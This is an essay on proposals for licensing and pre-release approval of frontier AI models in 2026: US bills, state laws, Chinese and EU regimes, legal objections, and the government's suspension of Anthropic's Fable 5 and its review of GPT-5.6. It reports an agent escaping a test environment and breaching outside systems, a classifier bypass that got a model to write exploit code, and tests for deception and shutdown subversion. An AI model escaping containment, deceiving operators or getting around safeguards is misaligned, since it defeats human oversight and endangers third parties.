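The argument became urgent in Washington in 2026, when Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said that advanced models might have to be "proven safe" before release, like drugs. The White House soon softened his remarks. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reported that in October the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for an approval system like the FDA's.

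The *Out of Control* article responds to Hassett with past delays in approving drugs and tests. It cites the beta blockers, the AIDS patients who protested outside the FDA in 1988, and the slow approval of tests early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It expects delay to do more harm with AI, because a general-purpose model is useful across the economy while a drug treats one disease. It argues that any safety assessment should count the lives that faster diagnosis or better hospital cybersecurity would save. It also argues that approval would favour large companies, which can afford to wait, and that it might violate the constitutional protection of free speech.

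Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that AI models resemble software and publishing more than medicine, though he accepts that the cybersecurity risks are real. He adds that American law usually punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of screening it. He warns that release decisions would become political under pre-approval, and points out that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while AI developers often work in cycles of months.

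His most important objection is that foreign developers would keep releasing models, including open-weight ones that anyone can download. American companies would bear the costs, and determined criminals would get similar abilities elsewhere. He would rather give CAISI more money for voluntary testing, develop safeguards against specific risks, and fix the insecure software that attackers already exploit.

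It is possible to add Castro's point to the formula. Let r be the share of the harm that refusing approval would actually prevent. The limit becomes

p < B / (B + rH)

If H = 1,000 B and a foreign model would cause half the harm anyway, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. If refusal would prevent only 1% of the harm, the limit rises to about 9%. The objection is therefore strong when an equally dangerous model is already available, and weak when the American model is well ahead. It also applies better to misuse than to misalignment, because a criminal can switch to a foreign model, but that model may not have the hidden aims of the one officials refused.

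According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, would rely on product liability instead of approval. The prospect of lawsuits would give companies a reason to be careful without delaying releases. But lawsuits may come too late, as Tutt argued in 2017.

### Where drug delay is a poor guide

The case against the FDA depends partly on the idea that wrong approvals correct themselves. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that a bad drug draws complaints, lawsuits and medical reviews, and then disappears, while nothing comparable forces officials to release a good drug. This is a fair description of many medicines. Research cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* found that about a third of the new drugs approved in the United States between 2001 and 2010 later needed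 significant safety action, most often a stronger warning.

A wrongly approved drug can be withdrawn, but a misaligned AI model might spread beyond recall. It could also harm people who never used it, whereas patients who take a drug at least hope to benefit from it themselves.

How much caution is justified also depends on the relative sizes of the two errors. Thalidomide injured about 10,000 people worldwide, and timolol might have saved up to 10,000 American lives a year. B and H are then of the same order, and under the formula approval can be justified even with a fairly high chance of danger. Critics of the FDA can reasonably say that it would be worth accepting a few more bad drugs to get many more good ones. If a dangerous AI model could do a thousand times more harm than a safe one does good, the same reasoning justifies much more caution.

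This reply could justify withholding approval from any model. If someone sets H at a million times B, the limit is one in a million, and no current evidence could show that a model meets it. Deaths caused by delay are also irreversible. A regulator should therefore have to explain how a particular model could do such exceptional harm before holding it back for long. It could decide faster on a model that will stay on the developer's servers, and has shown no sign of being able to escape them, than on one whose parameters will be published.

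## Licensing in bills and laws

In early December 2026, no American law required approval before the release of a frontier model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill that week to require it. Two rival proposals would let officials block dangerous models without generally requiring approval. China already requires permission for public AI services, mainly to control their content, and the European Union can restrict a model once it is on sale.

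### From a licence to a testing programme

The 2023 framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called for an independent oversight body to license AI developers. The outline from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal covers companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules.

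The outline would license developers and make testing a condition of the licence, but it would not require officials to approve each model's results. A company with a good testing programme could still decide what to do about an alarming result. The outline also has no compute threshold, deadline or fine. A law that still defined its scope by comparison with GPT-4 would now cover many ordinary models.

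The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill, would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. It lapsed when that Congress ended.

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a more modest bill in the U.S. Senate. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025; S. 2938) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. Nobody could deploy such a model without meeting these duties, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

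S. 2938 comes closer than most bills to naming misalignment as a danger. Its tests would estimate how likely a model is to deceive its operators, subvert a shutdown mechanism or pursue "goals that are different from those intended". Some of its definitions are too broad to be much use. A "loss-of-control scenario", for example, includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which ordinary chatbots do every day.

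Under the bill, the department would give the developer a report on the model's risks and recommend ways to contain them, but a developer that had cooperated fully could release the model even if it did badly on every test. This is not approval regulation by Carpenter and Ezell's definition, because the regulator cannot veto a release. A hostile official could still slow a release by repeatedly asking for more material, since the bill does not limit these requests. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban does not cover internal use.

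Its sponsors seem to have meant the programme as a step towards stricter oversight. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing. It would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### The bills of 2026

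A security incident in July 2026 made these questions more urgent. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face. The agent was using two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased prototype, and OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test.

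On 21 July, the day OpenAI took responsibility, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that it considers too dangerous. Companies would also have to build the technical means to comply.

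Representative Jay Obernolte proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Representative Lori Trahan among five original cosponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. Its duties grow with the size of the developer. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out three tiers, with the money counted over the previous three years:

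| Tier | Who falls into it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

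A company that spent $20 billion on AI but took in only $3 billion over the three years would not need a verifier. Under the text in the House of Representatives, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could not extend the law to dangerous models that had become cheap to train.

The July bill does not require developers to wait for the verifier before releasing a model. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then issue an emergency order. That order could cover development and internal use as well as deployment, so it could have applied to the prototype in the July incident. But no federal body could restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way, so the bill would also limit the government's power to act on weaker evidence.

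Senate negotiators considered a broader law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would put AI companies under a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. On 16 September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Senate leaders for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and evaluation before both internal and external deployment (ARI, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. Also that September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to models.

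Developers were also drafting bills. In October, Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might even make a dangerous release harder to stop than it was under existing law.

Some legislators want to ban the most dangerous systems instead of licensing them. Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill to ban superintelligence. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. Under a ban, officials don't have to judge each developer's safety case, but they still have to decide which systems it covers. That would be hard with the definition in S. 2938, which describes superintelligence partly as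 matching human performance "across most domains or tasks" and having a potential ability to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A developer could dispute every part of this definition, and settling the dispute would require much the same tests as licensing.

### Three proposals in December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier bills by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

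Of the bills and laws covered here, only Schiff's MONITOR Act has a full licensing regime. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and private verification organisations would examine the model. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as formalising what the Trump administration was already doing. The Center for American Progress likewise treats the go-ahead the government gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July as approval in practice.

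The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, was still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or how much it puts into developing them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

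Trahan's revision of FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three. It keeps private verification and has no binding federal safety standards.

| Proposal | Models or companies covered | Stage controlled | Examiner | Power to block | State law | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Developers of models like GPT-4, and of high-risk uses | The developer's business | Independent oversight body | Through the licence | Might share enforcement with states | An outline, never a bill |
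| S. 2938 (2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations | External deployment | Department of Energy | Only if the developer fails to cooperate | No provision | Introduced and sent to committee |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Over 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for big companies (July text) | None in advance; emergency orders cover all stages (July text) | Private auditors and verifiers | Yes, for imminent catastrophe (July text) | July text overrode some; the revision leaves stronger laws alone | Revised by Trahan |
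| MONITOR Act (2026) | Advanced models | Release | Private verifiers | Yes, by withholding approval | Leaves stronger laws alone | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act (2026) | Frontier models | Internal and external deployment | Government evaluators | Yes, if unacceptably dangerous | Leaves stronger laws alone | Discussion draft |

Hashim and colleagues rank SAFE as the strongest, although MONITOR is the one that requires a licence. Their ranking seems right on testing, because SAFE would place government staff inside a company, where they would see models long before release, and it covers internal use. MONITOR works better when officials do nothing, because the model stays unreleased. SAFE's power to block works only if a Secretary of Commerce decides to use it, perhaps against an important company and under pressure from the White House. A stronger law would keep SAFE's government testers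 and adopt MONITOR's rule that a model stays unreleased until officials approve it.

SAFE's emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not apply for 18 months. If developers replace their models every 120 days, they could release four generations in that time.

The older texts set no deadline for a safety review. S. 2938 gives testers no time limit, and the time limits in FRONTIER's July version apply only to emergency orders. S. 2938 sets a minimum fine but no maximum, while FRONTIER caps its fines, with a limit of $1 million per violation per day for ordinary breaches. SAFE's sponsors promise civil penalties, and their draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

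None of these proposals is likely to become law in its present form. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed will lapse. The sponsors would then have to start again in a Congress under Democratic control. SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy, who argues that companies should "show they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). One Republican sponsor is little support for a law that will probably need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

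### The states chose disclosure

California, New York and Illinois have laws for frontier developers, and all three rely on disclosure instead of licensing. In 2024 California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed the milder S.B. 53 a year later. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a similar prohibition, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it. Even under these prohibitions, the company would have judged the risk itself, and the state could have sued afterwards.

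For most of 2026, Congress seemed more likely to weaken these laws than to strengthen them. According to CSIS, the Trump administration regarded much AI regulation as an obstacle to winning a race with China. In June, a draft of the Great American AI Act included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override all three state frontier laws.

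FRONTIER's July text was narrower. It would have stopped states from adding transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk, but would have left general laws and rules on particular uses alone. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A company that had to file fifty different safety reports would certainly waste effort, including some of its safety staff's.

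In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the June draft the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but harmful overall because it overrode so much state law. His objection is especially strong against a disclosure law. If Congress replaces state reporting requirements with federal ones and forbids states to go further, it may remove the most likely source of a stricter rule.

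In November 2026 California gave an example of what that rule might look like. Newsom released recommendations for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and for a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) adds that the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Many leading developers are based in California, so the state could become the first real regulator of their releases while Congress is still debating.

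### China's permission to launch

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and file details with the authorities. In practice, provincial officials examine the application and test the model before passing the application to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The company cannot launch the service until it is registered, so the process works as an approval, although the Chinese term for it translates as "filing". By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.

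A technical document from 2024, which became the basis of a national standard the next year, gives the measures exact tests. It lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company has to write at least 2,000 test questions. It must also pass these checks:

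| Check | Required result |
|---|---|
| Sample of at least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions that the model should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| Harmless questions that the model should answer | No more than 5% refused |

The last check is a sensible one for any regulator to copy, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get perfect marks.

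These thresholds suit content control. A service can launch even if 100 answers in 1,000 are unacceptable, and the company can block the worst topics with a keyword filter. The same threshold would be useless for catastrophic risk. A model that tried to copy itself to an outside server in one run out of 1,000 would pass easily, even if the tests covered that behavior.

The 2024 document tells companies to pay attention to longer-term dangers, including models that deceive people, replicate themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it requires no test or score for them. The measures also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public, so they do not cover internal deployment.

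China therefore has a real approval regime, but mostly for a different danger. Its officials have processed hundreds of applications, which weakens the claim that no government could review general-purpose models before launch. This record is much weaker evidence on whether officials could judge a safety case for a misaligned model, a task that would take far longer than marking answers to a list of questions.

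### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, including with simulated attacks, to reduce the risks they find, to report serious incidents and to protect the models from theft. It does not require approval. A developer that signs the EU's voluntary code of practice also sends the Commission's AI Office a safety report at about the time of release, but does not wait for a reply before releasing the model.

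The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under the Act, it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, through an online connection or by examining the source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

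Before using these powers, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks its duties up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum is €600 million.

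A threat like this can influence developers before they release a model. A developer that expects the Commission to examine its model has a reason to test it properly, because losing access to the European market would cost more than most fines. But the Commission has to find the problem and justify its action while customers are already using the model. Withdrawal also achieves little once anyone has downloaded the model's parameters.

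### Free speech

The main constitutional objection to an American licence is that it would be a *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Courts presume that such requirements violate the First Amendment, so the government can rarely make someone submit a book to an official before publishing it.

Courts have not settled whether a model counts as speech. The best precedent for developers is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a panel of appeals judges ruled two to one that the government could not require a licence to export encryption source code, because programmers use code to communicate ideas. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could rule. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that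 unlocked DVDs. It agreed that code is speech but held that the government could regulate what the code did.

A frontier model seems closer to the DVD program. Its parameters are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument, and a licence based on hacking ability would concern what the model does. A company communicates nothing to the public when it trains a model or lets it run experiments internally, so a requirement to get permission for those stages should be easier to defend. A chatbot's answers look more like speech, though a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they are in 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

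The government's position would be weakest if officials judged models by their opinions. An American court would almost certainly strike down a test for political content like China's. A rule against explaining how to make a chemical weapon would fall in between, because it targets information but for a reason unrelated to viewpoint.

If a court did treat release as speech, it could demand safeguards that conflict with the most cautious kind of licensing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film licensing board, the Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof, that the delay must be short, and that the censor must go to court quickly to stop a film. A licensing regime would violate these requirements if it made the developer prove safety and kept the ban in place when officials missed their deadline.

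The reply is that *Freedman* concerned censorship of content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require the same safeguards for park permits that had nothing to do with the speaker's message. It required only clear standards and a way to challenge a refusal in court. A licence would therefore be more likely to be upheld if Congress defined dangers by what a model can do and kept political content out of the review. Publishing a model's parameters remains the hardest case, because it resembles publishing a book more than running a service does and is the only form of release that nobody can reverse.

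### Delegation to an agency

A federal licensing statute with a standard such as "no unreasonable risk of catastrophe" would probably survive the objection that it hands Congress's lawmaking power to an agency. Courts allow Congress to delegate decisions if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide them, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a law for lacking one since 1935. It rejected another such challenge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. Nuclear law has long used the phrase "adequate protection" without defining it.

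An agency that tried to create a licence under an old statute would have a much harder time, because *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. This is a good reason to pass a bill instead of relying on executive orders. The bill would still need careful wording. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so a vague definition of "frontier model" could keep the regulator in court for years.

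Some bills avoid these problems by giving the agency less discretion. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the models it covers, but Congress would have to pass a resolution to approve it. This requirement resolves the objection about delegation, but if training methods that need less compute made the compute threshold useless, both houses would have to act before the department could respond.

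MONITOR's use of private verifiers raises a related question, because Congress cannot give government power to an unaccountable private body. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court accepted a private company's role in running the subsidy fund because the agency still made the final decisions. A verifier could similarly run the tests and make a recommendation, as long as officials decide whether to approve the model.

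### Fair procedure and secret evidence

The Constitution also forbids the government from taking property or liberty without *due process*, which normally means notice, reasons and a chance to be heard. In emergencies, the hearing can come later. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the Supreme Court let the FDA seize a food supplement before any hearing because the owner could contest the seizure in court afterwards. FRONTIER's emergency orders follow this pattern, and the developer also gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first unless the danger is too immediate.

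Classified tests are a harder problem, since a developer cannot answer evidence it has never seen. In a similar case, *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a military site. A federal appeals court held that the government could keep its classified evidence secret but had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would run classified tests but give the developer a formal report on the results. A licensing law should give developers at least that much information, and should have a judge with security clearance check whatever they cannot see.

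Developers might also object to handing over their parameters, which are among the most valuable trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker had no claim over data it submitted knowing how the government might use it, because accepting that use was a condition of selling a dangerous product. The ruling helps an AI regulator, but it only settles who bears the legal risk. An extra copy of the parameters on a government computer could still be stolen, so officials would do better to test the model on the developer's own servers whenever they can.

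## How the US government reviewed model releases in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls, requests and private meetings to force one developer's newest models off the market and delay a model launch by another, although no statute let it license AI. This is the closest the United States has come to pre-deployment approval of AI models.

### An order that disclaims licensing

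The administration started with voluntary testing, announcing on 5 May that several developers would give CAISI early access to their models. Some officials went further and publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. The White House drafted an executive order but shelved it after companies and some of its own officials objected, according to EY. The original draft included a request for developers to provide access up to 90 days before release, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

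President Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". It also required them to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and the two would jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

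The 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to the first trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. The order sets no limit on how long the model can stay with those partners.

Under Section 3(c) of the order, the section cannot be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, because it invoked no statute that would support one. But the disclaimer applies only to its own section, and another clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

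### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work, while Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger safeguards. These included *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped the company attack these safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. None found a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The administration still tried to stop the release, according to an Axios report cited by 9to5Mac.

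Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get an "individually-validated license" before making either of two models available abroad or to any foreigner (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a 2026 Bloomberg report reposted by News Times). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, three days after one of them, Fable, went on sale.

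The government gave several reasons. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that he had declined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Several sources said officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order.

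Anthropic disputed almost all of this. It said officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

It is unclear from the public record what the two sides said on the phone, because most accounts come from anonymous sources or people with a stake in the dispute. The evidence on the technical question is better. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, even its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code.

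Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it badly wanted its models back. But it named the models it had compared. Fox Business reported the opposite view, that the bypass had opened Mythos' full hacking abilities, but the government published no evidence for this. If Anthropic was right, suspending Fable prevented almost none of the harm that the Amazon technique made possible, since attackers could use other models. Officials might still have worried that a small bypass would lead someone to a larger one.

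### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Commerce had treated the old safeguards as inadequate, but according to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

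Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when he let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 but kept the ban on Fable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew all the controls, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

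Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would assign staff to work beside government testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly and supply computing power for government research. Anthropic accepted these conditions during private talks about getting its product back on sale. A licensing law might well impose similar conditions on every frontier developer.

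### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick had sent an *"is informed" letter*, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. He cited two legal powers, one allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and the other covering items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), using these grounds to restrict every foreign person worldwide was unprecedented.

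It is also doubtful that a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt, because the user receives only the answer and not the model's parameters or code. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce treated remote use of software as outside its export rules. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under those rules, which suggests that some legislators thought Commerce lacked the power to regulate it.

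Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against a reply Commerce could make, that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. It cites the rules for ordinary software, under which showing source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export but sharing the machine-readable version does not, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

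Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Courts usually dismiss a case once the disputed order is gone, so they may not decide whether such an order is lawful until Commerce uses the power again.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the release. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The source also said Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

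On 26 June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, each of which the government had approved. OpenAI had expected to release the model in stages, but not under this much control, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the strongest version of the model had found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack. It had not produced a complete working attack by itself under the test conditions, so OpenAI placed it below the "critical" level in its safety framework. One reason the company gave for a phased release was that benchmarks could not capture every way people might use the model. But it objected to long-term government control of access, arguing that this would keep the best tools from users, including cyber defenders.

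CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks (Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026)). On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days after the limited preview began.

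OpenAI said it had received a green light. A White House official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

### The unpublished framework

Both companies had asked for a clearer process, and the executive order required one by the start of August. On 3 August the White House announced that the voluntary framework was complete but did not reveal its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who said the framework was not classified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August the White House went through the framework with invited companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft.

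*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people at the meetings. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. This seems broader than the executive order, which bases the designation on hacking ability alone. Officials from several agencies review the models, and they want each one to be as close to its final form as possible. That makes the results more relevant to what customers will use, but officials may find a problem when the company is almost ready to launch.

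During the 30 days, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it, and employees have only limited access. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) interprets the access limit as applying to the company's own staff. If so, it would be a rare restriction on internal deployment, but it would start only when the developer submitted a nearly finished model, which the company could already have used for months in its own research.

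The framework excludes open-weight models. This spares small developers and researchers a review, but it also exempts models that can't be withdrawn once released. Nolan reports that some companies that release open-weight models dislike the exemption because they fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

The framework's secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether officials follow it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) could not establish which models it covered or whether it let developers share a model with foreign governments.

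### An accord and outside auditors

On 29 September, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Five days later he announced a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Its leaders are director of national intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). When the task force started work in mid-October, it told developers to report incidents and warned that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

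The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed on dates for four of its goals. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models. The companies also set January dates for control standards and reviews by their boards, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

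Continuous monitoring could cover things that a 30-day review of hacking ability does not, including how a company uses its models internally. But the accord has no penalty for missing a deadline, and each company hires its own auditor, so it could shop for a lenient one, a risk Anthropic has warned about. Under the reported terms, auditors also can't stop a release.

### How the reviews compare with an approval process

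| Feature | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Another company's report of a bypass, after release | "Mythos-like" ability, before release | Closed, state-of-the-art model with national security risks |
| Standard | Acceptable "diversion risks", with no published definition | None published | None known |
| Examiner | CAISI tested; the Commerce Secretary decided | CAISI tested; unclear who decided | Officials from several agencies |
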